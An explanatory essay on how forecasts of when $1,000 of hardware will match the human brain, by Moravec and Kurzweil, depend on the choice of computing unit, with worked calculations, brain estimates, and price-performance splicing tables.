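# Why hardware forecasts like those in The Singularity Is Near depend on how computing power is measured

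## What does a forecast of brain-level hardware need to measure?

Since the 1980s, several writers have tried to predict the year an affordable computer will match a human brain's computing power. The best-known attempts are by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005. Both estimated the brain's computing power, drew a curve of how much computing power a fixed sum of money had bought over the decades, and extended the curve until it reached that estimate. They took the resulting date as evidence about when machines might match human intelligence, though both accepted that someone would also have to create the software.

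"Computing power" covers several different things. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists the number and type of operations a machine performs per second, the amount of memory it has, and the speed at which it can move information from one place to another. A machine can be strong on one of these and weak on another. A forecaster therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice affects the estimates for the brain and the machine, as well as the rate at which machines are projected to improve.

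### Brain terms and machine terms

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. Each neuron has a long fibre, the axon, whose branches end very close to other neurons, at junctions called synapses. When the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon. At a synapse, it can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the next neuron's voltage up or down. The strength of the push varies between synapses, and modellers often represent it with a single number per synapse, the synaptic weight. Brain cells also signal in other ways, such as through gases that diffuse through the tissue and direct electrical contacts between cells. But according to Carlsmith, the most common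 way of estimating the brain's computing power counts only spikes arriving at synapses.

For the machine, the basic unit is the operation, a step that turns inputs into an output and that the analyst has decided to count as one. A floating-point operation is an arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers that the computer stores as digits and an exponent, like 6.02 × 10²³. FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations per second. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, counts only additions and multiplications on 64-bit numbers, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Makers of AI chips usually quote speeds for much shorter numbers, which their chips process faster.

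MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, is an older measure. An instruction is a single command to a processor, such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory, or jumping to another part of the program if a result is zero. Some instructions take longer than others, so a processor's MIPS figure depends on the mix of instructions it runs. Moravec used MIPS, while Kurzweil used "calculations per second" without specifying what counts as one calculation.

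A machine's theoretical peak speed is its number of processor cores multiplied by the clock cycles per second and the operations each core can perform per cycle. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, has 13.79 million cores running at 1.55 billion cycles per second. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its peak as 2.736 exaflop/s, or 2.736 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which works out to 128 operations per core per cycle. No program can exceed this peak, and in practice programs fall short of it, often because the arithmetic units have to wait for data.

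A benchmark is a standard task whose running time on each machine is converted into a score. The TOP500 ranking uses Linpack, which solves a dense system of linear equations, meaning one in which nearly every equation involves nearly every unknown (TOP500, *The Linpack Benchmark*). Solving *n* such equations takes about 2*n*³/3 operations, so a machine that solves 30,000 of them in 18 seconds does about 1.8 × 10¹³ operations and scores 10¹² FLOP/s. The supercomputer LineShine scored 2.198 exaflop/s (2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), about 80 percent of its peak. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that it still ranked first in November with the same score.

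Another measure is traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a machine follows the links of a large network. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses TEPS to gauge how well a computer moves information around internally.

### From three numbers to a date

Fix a budget, say $1,000, and count money in units of that budget. Let B be the brain's score, P the score that one budget buys today, and g the factor by which score per dollar grows each year, so that g = 1.5 means 50% more every year. After *t* years the budget buys P × gᵗ. The machine catches up with the brain when

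P × gᵗ = B

Dividing by P and taking logarithms of both sides gives *t* × log(g) = log(B/P), and so

crossing date = today + log(B/P) / log(g)

The logarithm can have any base, but base 10 is convenient because log(B/P) is then the number of orders of magnitude between the machine and the brain.

Suppose that in 2026 $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that the brain's score is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and that the computing power $1,000 buys grows tenfold every four years. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a survey by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, found roughly that growth rate for the preceding quarter of a century. The annual growth factor g is then the fourth root of ten, about 1.78, and its base-10 logarithm is 0.25. The gap is four orders of magnitude, so closing it takes 4 / 0.25 = 16 years, which gives a forecast of 2042.

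If the brain's score, B, is really 10¹⁹, the date moves to 2046, and if it is 10¹⁷, the date moves to 2038. At this rate of growth, each order of magnitude of error in B shifts the date by four years, whatever the other numbers are. An error in P has the same effect in the opposite direction. Much of the method's appeal is that misjudging the brain's score by a factor of a thousand changes the forecast by only twelve years.

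Estimates of B differ so widely that the date of the crossing is still uncertain by decades. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, a range of 16 orders of magnitude. With the P and g of the example, the lowest estimate puts the crossing in 2018 and the highest puts it 64 years later, in 2082. The full range probably overstates the serious disagreement, since AI Impacts itself did not find some of the estimates credible. But a range of eight orders of magnitude would still leave 32 years of uncertainty.

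Errors in g, by contrast, stretch or shrink the whole wait. In the example, a gap of four orders of magnitude took 16 years to close. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* looked at the cheapest hardware between 2011 and 2017 and found that price-performance improved tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. At that pace, the same gap takes 40 to 64 years to close. For graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a tenfold improvement every 8.2 years, or every 6.9 years for the GPU models used in machine learning. At those rates, the wait is about 33 or 28 years.

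More recent data still leave the wait uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers of AI chips got per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That growth rate implies a wait of 23 years, with a range of 18 to 30. But performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled every year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Fitting g to the slow period alone would give a wait of about 158 years, compared with 13 for the fast period. Neither period is long enough to use alone. These forecasts need data from a long span of time, which has to include very different kinds of machines.

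### One unit, and the right one

The formula only works if B, P and g are all based on the same unit of computing power. B/P has to be a pure number, so dividing a brain score in FLOP/s by a machine score in MIPS gives a meaningless result without a conversion rate between the two.

Units are easy to confuse even within one family of measures. Epoch AI measures chip performance in bit-operations per second, which is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought 1.4 × 10¹⁵. If the chips work on 16-bit numbers, that is just under 10¹⁴ ordinary operations per second, close to the value of P in the example. A reader who mistook bit-operations per second for FLOP/s would set P sixteen times too high and, at tenfold growth every four years, put the crossing almost five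 years too early.

Growth rates also differ between units. AI Impacts estimates that since the 1940s, MIPS per dollar has grown tenfold about every five years and FLOP/s per dollar about every 7.7 years. The growth rate g therefore has to use the same measure as the other two numbers.

Besides being consistent, the unit has to reflect whatever limits the work. A lecture on computer performance at Princeton University illustrates this with airliners. Concorde flew at 1,350 miles an hour with 132 passengers, and the Boeing 747 at 610 miles an hour with 470. Concorde is more than twice as good for one person in a hurry, but the 747 leads when speed is multiplied by passengers, with 286,700 passenger-miles an hour to Concorde's 178,200. A 747 can carry 470 people across 3,500 miles of ocean in one flight of under six hours. A single Concorde would need four crossings with passengers and three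 empty return flights, about 18 hours in the air. A forecast of when a cheaper plane will match Concorde would therefore differ for the lone traveller and the crowd, even with more careful measurements of airspeed.

The ranking of computers also depends on what is measured. A processor with a high peak speed gets little done if data reaches it slowly or doesn't fit in memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, storing all the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he didn't have, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. More FLOP/s would have sped up that work, but with enough memory the program wouldn't have needed to do it.

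Carlsmith, who recounts the case, uses FLOP/s anyway. He assumes that memory, data movement and other resources are available in whatever amounts the arithmetic needs, but grants that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. His brain figures therefore cannot be used directly to identify which actual computer would be good enough. A forecaster who compares such a figure with the peak speed of real machines ignores this assumption. If memory or data movement is the real limit, and gets cheaper more slowly than arithmetic, the forecast date will be too early.

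### Simulating a brain, matching it, counting its activity

Even with a sound unit, B depends on what "as powerful as a brain" means. Forecasts tend to run three meanings together.

*Simulating* a brain means running a program that tracks how the brain's parts change from moment to moment. The computing power required depends on how small those parts are. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 study of brain emulation that AI Impacts summarises, estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons and 10²⁵ for a model that includes the chemistry inside the cells. In the worked example, that difference of seven orders of magnitude shifts the forecast by 28 years. Nobody yet knows how much detail a faithful simulation could leave out.

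To *match* a brain is to do what it can do, by any method. Only the inputs and outputs count, such as a description of a software problem going in and working code coming out within an hour. Matching a thing can take far less computation than simulating it. Any computer can match a pocket calculator's sum of two numbers with one addition, but a program that tracked the voltage in each of the calculator's transistors during the sum would need vastly more arithmetic.

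Carlsmith wants to estimate how much computing power is needed to match the brain, and uses an analogy to explain why the brain gives only limited help. Someone wants to build a brick bridge, and the only bridge nearby is steel. By working out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, the builder can learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how few would do, because the steel bridge may be inefficient. Similarly, a brain-based figure can at best show that a certain number of FLOP/s is enough, and a cleverer method might need far fewer. The computer scientist Paul Christiano expects the gap between that figure and the true minimum to be small for at least some tasks, those where the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. If Christiano is right, brain data are better evidence of the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

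*Counting physical activity* means adding up events, usually the spikes that arrive at synapses each second. This is the easiest of the three to estimate because it requires no theory of what the events accomplish. But to compare the count with a computer's speed, a forecaster has to decide how many computer operations are equivalent to one spike at one synapse. In the example, the choice between one operation and a thousand moves the crossing date by twelve years.

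A forecast can shift between all three meanings in a few lines. It starts with a count of spikes, estimates the computing power needed to simulate each one, and then presents the date when hardware reaches the total as the date when machines will match what people can do. Carlsmith found it not entirely clear which meaning Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind, although there is some support for the one about matching what people can do. Kurzweil did separate two of the meanings to some degree, giving a much higher figure for simulating an individual personality than for reproducing what regions of the brain do.

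## How did Moravec and Kurzweil put a number on the brain?

Moravec built robots that navigated by camera, so he knew roughly how many computer instructions it takes to find an edge in a picture. Because the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, also finds edges, he could work out how fast a computer must be to do the retina's job. He then multiplied that speed by how much larger the brain is than the retina. Carlsmith calls this kind of scaling the "functional method" in his report, published by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Kurzweil began by counting the brain's connections and later adopted Moravec's approach as well.

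### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treats the retina as a device that takes in pictures of about a million points. For each small patch, it signals whether the light differs from one side to the other (an edge) or from one moment to the next (motion). About a million nerve fibres carry the results to the brain, so Moravec counts a million detections per picture, at about ten pictures a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. That gives

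10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Scaling up his estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

That comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together, so his figure estimates the computing power needed to match what the brain does without simulating each neuron.

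The retina half of the calculation is based on decades of experience with working vision programs. Scaling up to the brain is less certain, because it assumes that a cubic millimetre of any brain tissue does as much useful computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. The ratio of volumes is also imprecise. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes its volume at most 0.05 cubic centimetres and the brain at least 30,000 times larger. A ratio of 100,000 requires a retina of 0.015 cubic centimetres.

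Moravec's earlier figures show how much the estimate depends on scaling. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second. For *Mind Children* (1988), he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10¹⁴. His figure for the retina itself stayed at 10⁹ throughout.

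### Objections to the retina method

The journal that published the 1998 article also ran comments on it, with Moravec's replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Hanson (1998) complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections. Moravec agreed that he had written a popular chapter and said he was better at making up ideas than defending them.

Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the 2008 study of brain emulation, doubted that the retina, a flat and highly optimised structure, could stand in for the dense three-dimensional network of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He also preferred to scale up from the retina by the number of neurons, and concluded that Moravec's total might be 10 to 100 times too small. But his own figures imply that it is 10 to 100 times too large. If the brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons and the retina has 10⁸, the multiplier is 1,000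 to 10,000 instead of Moravec's 100,000.

Moravec justified using volume by arguing that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size. He therefore expected evolution to maximize computing per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He granted that the retina might be untypical. Because vision matters so much and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, evolution may have packed unusually dense computing into it, which would make his estimate of 10¹⁴ too high. The estimate would be too low if tissue that doesn't have to be transparent has evolved better designs.

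Another commentator, Paul Hughes, argued that structures inside each neuron might also compute, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started from the output of the whole retina, so his figure already included whatever its cells do internally. This is probably the best argument for his method, but it holds only if the vision programs do everything the retina does. If the retina also does work that nobody has yet recognised, 100 instructions per detection is too few.

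Moravec found some support for his brain figure in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match that speed, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But he had no measurement of that efficiency. If his brain figure had been 10 billion MIPS, he would have needed an efficiency of one in 3,000, which is not obviously less plausible.

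### Kurzweil's connections and regions

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, took 100 billion neurons, gave each an average of 1,000 connections, and assumed 200 calculations per second at each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ cps

Kurzweil called the result conservatively high, and the rate of 200 signals a second is one reason to agree. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumed that a connection takes five milliseconds to reset, which limits it to 200 signals a second. The calculation uses this maximum, so it treats every connection in the brain as constantly active. At an average of one signal a second, the same multiplication would give 10¹⁴.

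By 2005 Kurzweil relied mainly on the functional method. He started with Moravec's estimate for the retina but scaled it up by weight. The retina's image-processing layer has about 0.02 grams of neurons, and the brain weighs 75,000 times as much, so the estimate for the whole brain is again about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

He based his next estimate on human hearing. Lloyd Watts and colleagues had written software that locates a sound from the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. Watts estimated that doing this as well as a person takes 10¹¹ cps. The brain regions that do this contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplied by 1,000 and got 10¹⁴ cps.

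Kurzweil based one estimate on a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation needed about 10⁸ calculations per second (cps), or 10⁴ per neuron. He multiplied the per-neuron figure by 10¹¹ neurons to get 10¹⁵ cps for the whole brain.

Kurzweil took the agreement between these estimates as evidence that the approach works. But the agreement depends on his having scaled the retina by weight and the cerebellum by number of neurons. Scaling both by neurons lowers the retina-based estimate to about 10¹² cps and leaves the cerebellum-based one at 10¹⁵, a thousand times higher. Scaling both by size leaves the retina-based estimate at 10¹⁴ but raises the cerebellum-based one, because the cerebellum has about three-quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume, according to *Will our children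 become cyborgs?* (2024), a programmer's review of Kurzweil's latest book. The cerebellum would then need 7.5 × 10¹⁴ cps and the whole brain 7.5 × 10¹⁵, which is 75 times the retina-based estimate.

Kurzweil started with a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ cps and raised it to 10¹⁶ to be on the safe side. He used this figure for "functional simulation", which reproduces what each brain region does without copying its individual neurons. He defended this approach by comparing it to devices that stand in for the pancreas, which measure glucose and release insulin without needing to simulate each cell of the organ.

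Kurzweil thought that copying a particular person's memories, skills and personality might require simulating individual neurons and their parts. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections per neuron, 10² signals per second at each connection, and 10³ calculations per signal. The result is 10¹⁹ cps, a thousand times the figure for functional simulation.

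### What is one calculation?

Moravec measured computing power by counting the instructions a general-purpose computer executes, in millions per second (MIPS). When Sandberg worried that MIPS depend heavily on the benchmark and the type of processor, Moravec replied that he used the term as a convenient common notation. His figures for recent machines came from several suites of benchmark programs, which usually agreed to within a factor of two.

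Many instructions do no arithmetic, however. *Will our children become cyborgs?* points out that an addition isn't really finished until another instruction stores the result in memory. If each addition needs one instruction to fetch a number, one to add and one to store the result, 10¹⁴ instructions per second contain only about 3 × 10¹³ additions. Restating Moravec's estimate in FLOP/s would therefore change the number of operations counted for each detection, and so the total, but not the ratio of brain to retina.

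In Kurzweil's 2001 estimate, one calculation is one signal handled at one connection. A computer may need several steps to do the same, and his total depends on how many:

| What one signal at one connection takes | Brain's score |
|---|---|
| One calculation, as in the 2001 essay | 2 × 10¹⁶ cps |
| One multiplication and one addition, as in a simple artificial neural network | 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Five instructions: fetch the signal, fetch the connection's weight, multiply, add, store | 10¹⁷ instructions per second |
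| 1,000 calculations, as in the 2005 estimate for copying a person | 2 × 10¹⁹ cps |

The count of neurons, connections and signals is the same in every row. Kurzweil's 2001 total, 2 × 10¹⁶, counts signals. His 2005 total, 10¹⁶, is similar in size but is a rounded-up estimate of the computing needed to do the brain's work.

Kurzweil also changed the unit for machines. In the 2001 essay, he plotted a century of computers by instructions per second per $1,000. From 2000 onwards, he assumed that machines would mostly perform "neural net connection calculations", which he estimated were at least a hundred times cheaper than a Pentium processor's ordinary calculations. This makes some sense, since his brain figure also counts connections. But he estimated that a hundredfold saving would bring the date forward by about six years, so without it the essay's date for a $1,000 machine to match the brain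 would move from 2023 to about 2029.

Kurzweil measured supercomputers in FLOP/s. He expected IBM's planned Blue Gene machine to reach 10¹⁵ calculations per second, which he also gave as a billion megaflops, and called this one twentieth of the brain's capacity. That comparison counts each signal as one floating-point operation. If each signal counted as two operations, Blue Gene would have had 1/40 of the brain's capacity, and at 1,000 operations per signal it would have had 1/20,000.

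Moravec didn't think signals were worth counting at all. In the same exchange of comments, Sandberg had used them to estimate the cortex's computing power. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns, small groups of neurons, and linked each to about 1% of the others, for 10¹⁴ links in all. At 100 spikes a second and one instruction per spike, the cortex needs 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS, which is a hundred times Moravec's total and close to Kurzweil's. Moravec answered that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it", and that the amount of useful computing a signal contributes depends on how the brain is built.

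### The dates

Moravec expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only once they cost less than people, and suggested $1,000 as the price of such a machine's "brain". Kurzweil used the same sum.

| Work | Brain's score | Supercomputer | Cheap machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children* (1988), as Moravec recalled it in 2004 | 10¹³ operations per second | – | $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030 |
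| Moravec (1998) | 10¹⁴ instructions per second | about 2008 | $1,000 in the 2020s |
| Kurzweil (2001) | 2 × 10¹⁶ cps | 2010 | $1,000 around 2020 or 2023 |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | 10¹⁶ cps | early 2010s | $1,000 around 2020, 2023 or 2025 |

Moravec had earlier been more optimistic. His late-1970s article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* put the gap between brains and the computers of the day at a factor of a million and suggested that engineers could close it in ten years. Moravec explains that he had imagined an Apollo-scale project to wire together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers for a few billion dollars. When no such project happened, he began asking when ordinary buyers could afford the hardware.

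The three dates Kurzweil gave in 2005 come from different assumptions about the machine. His chart of personal computers reached 10¹⁶ cps in 2025, while the growth formula in the appendix gave 2023. For the 2020 date, he assumed that specialised chips would do repetitive work more cheaply and that users could borrow idle processors over the internet. Borrowed processors are hard to reconcile with a $1,000 price, because other people have paid for them. He also gave the 2020 date in a *Forbes* article, excerpted in Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005).

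Kurzweil halved his estimate of the brain's computing power between 2001 and 2005, but his 2023 date did not change. In the formula, computing power per dollar is growing so fast by then that it reaches 10¹⁶ cps in late 2022 and 2 × 10¹⁶ about a year later. Kurzweil argued more generally that even large errors in the brain estimate would delay his forecasts by only a few years.

### The lower figure of 2024

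In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects the Singularity, when people merge with AI and vastly expand their intelligence, around 2045. But according to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, his estimate for the brain is now 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a hundredth of the figure he used in 2005.

The most likely explanation is that Kurzweil dropped his safety margin. In a Q&A on his website, he writes that he had derived about 10¹⁴ cps for *The Singularity Is Near* and used a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ "to be conservative". In a passage quoted by Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a page of extracts from the book, he recalls already arguing in a 1993 debate with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that about 10¹⁴ calculations per second would be needed to begin to emulate human intelligence. In a 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says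 Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he said "about a trillion", which is a hundred times lower than 10¹⁴ and may have been a slip of the tongue.

Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing by around 2023 came true on time by the 2024 estimate of the brain, but not by the 2005 estimate. He told Science Friday that the latest machine on his price-performance chart does 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, so $1,000 buys 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. That is slightly more than the 2024 estimate, but about 74 times less than the 10¹⁶ he had expected $1,000 to buy.

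Even the 135 billion figure needs some care because, as the programmer's review points out, the last two machines on the chart are Google's Tensor Processing Units, which are chips specialised for AI. Customers can rent them but not buy them, so Kurzweil had to work out a purchase price to plot them alongside computers that people could buy.

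## How is a century of different computers placed on one curve?

Kurzweil's price-performance chart puts mechanical calculators, personal computers and AI chips on one curve of calculations per second per constant dollar, though no program ever ran on all of them. Anyone drawing such a chart has to score each machine on a task it could do, then use machines scored on two tasks to convert one score into the other. Economists call this splicing, and an error in any conversion factor moves every later point.

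### The points on Kurzweil's chart

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil fitted a formula to the machines of the twentieth century. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys and x is the number of centuries since 1900, then

log₁₀(S) = 6 × 3.4ˣ − 11

S is 10⁻⁵ for 1900, or roughly one calculation a day, and about 2.5 × 10⁹ for 2000. Its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. The appendix doesn't list the machines, so a reader can't use it to redraw the curve in another unit.

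The investor Steve Jurvetson has kept a version of the chart up to date. *122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update* (2021) includes a machine from the 1890 US census as an early point. That machine, Herman Hollerith's tabulator, could count punched cards but couldn't subtract, multiply or divide. When readers asked Jurvetson to add Google's AI chips, he had no published price or chip-level speed, so he assumed 180 trillion operations per second. He later got detailed figures from Google and found he had slightly overestimated the chips' performance per dollar.

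*The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) includes Nvidia's Hopper chips among its recent points and describes them as having "8-bit performance optimized for AI models". If the chart uses that speed, a calculation at the top of the curve uses numbers with only 256 possible values, far fewer than the five-digit numbers in a Victorian clerk's sums could take. The last point is a prediction for 2026, based on a chip from Mythic, a company Jurvetson has invested in.

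A reader, Ross Pantone, objected to using operations per dollar. Some designs that work more like the brain solve a problem with fewer operations, so the measure can miss their advantage. Pantone preferred to measure the cost of solving a given task. Jurvetson replied that a measure that applies to all computation stays useful for longer. That is true, but the chart can cover every machine only because it doesn't specify the size of a calculation.

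### Nordhaus's unit of work

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus scored 253 devices in a unit he called CPS, for computations per second, and published his conversions. One CPS is the speed of a person working by hand who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

For machines up to about 1944, Nordhaus relied mainly on addition time, and he treated multiplication as repeated addition if a machine couldn't multiply. For later ones he also had formulas by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation and by Moravec. Moravec's formula is

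computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The word length is the number of bits the machine handles at once. The numerator estimates how much information an instruction handles, and the denominator is the average time per operation for a mix of seven additions to one multiplication. Halving the addition and multiplication times doubles the score, while doubling the memory adds only 1 to the numerator.

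The next link is MIPS, a scale on which the VAX 11-780 minicomputer is rated at 1 by convention. Nordhaus put that machine at about 150 million CPS. For computers from the 1990s onwards, he used SPEC, a suite of test programs that includes chess, file compression and weather modelling. Many of his scores came from a table by McCallum, *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, which lists addition times, Linpack results and several versions of SPEC alongside a single "normalized" MIPS figure.

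Nordhaus converted supercomputer scores at a rough rate of 475 CPS per FLOP/s. His CPS is therefore a much smaller unit than Kurzweil's cps, despite the similar name. Someone who mistook CPS for instructions per second would overstate a machine's power by a factor of 150 and, at tenfold growth every four years, put the crossing date almost nine years too early. AI Impacts also found that the scale on a 2001 version of Nordhaus's chart differed from Moravec's by about seven orders of magnitude, and suspected a labelling mistake.

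Nordhaus used simple arithmetic to check the spliced series for drift. His colleague Ray Fair ran a trillion additions on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer in 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. Moravec's formula converts these times to a speed 4.7 × 10¹¹ times that of a person, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ in the spliced series. The 15% gap is reassuringly small over eleven orders of magnitude. But the test relies on Moravec's formula, and on addition alone the Dell was only about 2 × 10¹⁰ times as fast as a person, roughly a twentieth of either figure.

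### How steep is the curve?

Nordhaus estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell in each period. He reported logarithmic rates, which the table converts into ordinary annual growth in computing per dollar.

| Period | Growth per year | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 380 |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 5.1 |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 5.4 |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 6.3 |
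| 1975–1985 | 24% | 10.7 |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 3.1 |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 3.8 |

Kurzweil's formula agrees well with Nordhaus's average rate of improvement since 1945 but badly with his earlier figures. Between 1945 and 2000, the formula gives a gain of ten orders of magnitude, and Nordhaus's average rate gives just under eleven. The formula has computing per dollar rising about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, but Nordhaus's median cost of computing fell less than sixfold between the late nineteenth century and the 1940s. This is probably partly because Nordhaus included running costs and took the median device of each period, while Kurzweil's measure uses the price of the machine and his chart follows the best machines. Nordhaus also warned of large errors in the data from before 1945, where estimates for the same machine could differ threefold.

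The disagreement matters because Kurzweil's case for ever-faster growth depends on the shape of the whole curve. Nordhaus found a sharp break around 1944, followed by a slowdown and then a spurt. Growth also hasn't accelerated since 2000 on Kurzweil's own figures. His formula had growth at tenfold every four years in 2000, but growth from the formula's value for that year to the 1.35 × 10¹⁴ cps per $1,000 on his latest chart averages tenfold every 4.9 years.

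Another of Kurzweil's charts shows how one measure can stall while others keep rising. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that his 2005 chart of processor clock speed relied on industry projections for 2001 to 2016. Clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004, but the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially as makers put several processor cores on each chip.

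Nordhaus was also wary of modern benchmarks, because none of them weights its tasks by economic importance. SPEC, for instance, included a quantum physics problem that few people run at home. He compared 30 personal computers on two office benchmarks over eleven months and found logarithmic growth of 38% a year on one and 24% on the other. The standard errors were about 20 percentage points, so that gap could easily be noise. From 1992 to 2002, logarithmic growth in performance per dollar was 52% a year on one of those benchmarks, WorldBench, and 62% on Nordhaus's own index. This gap is less likely to be noise, because the standard errors were only two or three points. It compounds to a factor of 2.7 over ten years, though the two samples contained different machines.

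Nordhaus thought that, if anything, his index understated progress, because early machines couldn't do many of today's tasks at any price. This is a good reason to think computers became more useful than their arithmetic speed suggests, but it doesn't help much in choosing a conversion factor.

AI Impacts had similar trouble when it tried to build a series in FLOP/s per dollar. Some sources reported "FLOPS" without explaining how they were measured, and others gave theoretical peaks. Two benchmarks also gave substantially different results for the same machines at different times, apparently after updates.

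### A splice in numbers

Suppose a forecaster has a series in 32-bit FLOP/s and wants to add Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip. Epoch AI's hardware table lists a 16-bit speed for it but no 32-bit speed. Epoch AI estimates that each dollar spent on this chip buys 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, so $1,000 buys 2.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. To convert this to 32-bit terms, the forecaster needs a chip with both speeds listed, and the table has several.

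| Chip used for the splice | 32-bit FLOP/s | 16-bit FLOP/s | Conversion factor | $1,000 of TPU v6e in 32-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 16 | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Nvidia V100 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 7.5 | 3.0 × 10¹³ |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4 | 5.6 × 10¹³ |
| Nvidia L40 | 9.1 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

Each of the four factors is correct for its own chip. The 16-bit speeds come from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The factor depends on how much of the chip its designers devoted to these circuits, so no single factor converts 32-bit speed to 16-bit speed for every chip.

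The choice changes the TPU's figure by a factor of eight, and it also changes the figure for every later chip converted in the same way. If one calculation counts as one 32-bit operation and computing power per dollar grows tenfold every four years, $1,000 would buy Kurzweil's 2005 figure for the brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, in 11.4 years starting from the A100 and in 7.8 years starting from the L40.

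### Growth in AI chips, by precision

The growth rate for AI chips depends heavily on which numbers they work with. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, from 2016, with the GB300, from 2025, which costs 5.5 times as much after inflation and performs about 200 times as many bit-operations per second. Epoch AI also lists speeds at fixed precisions for the P100 and for Blackwell Ultra, the processor in the GB300. Dividing the gains in speed by 5.5 gives the gains per dollar:

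| Measure | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Growth per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations | 8-fold | 1.5-fold | 4% |
| 16-bit operations | 125-fold | 23-fold | 40% |
| Bit-operations | 200-fold | 37-fold | 47% |

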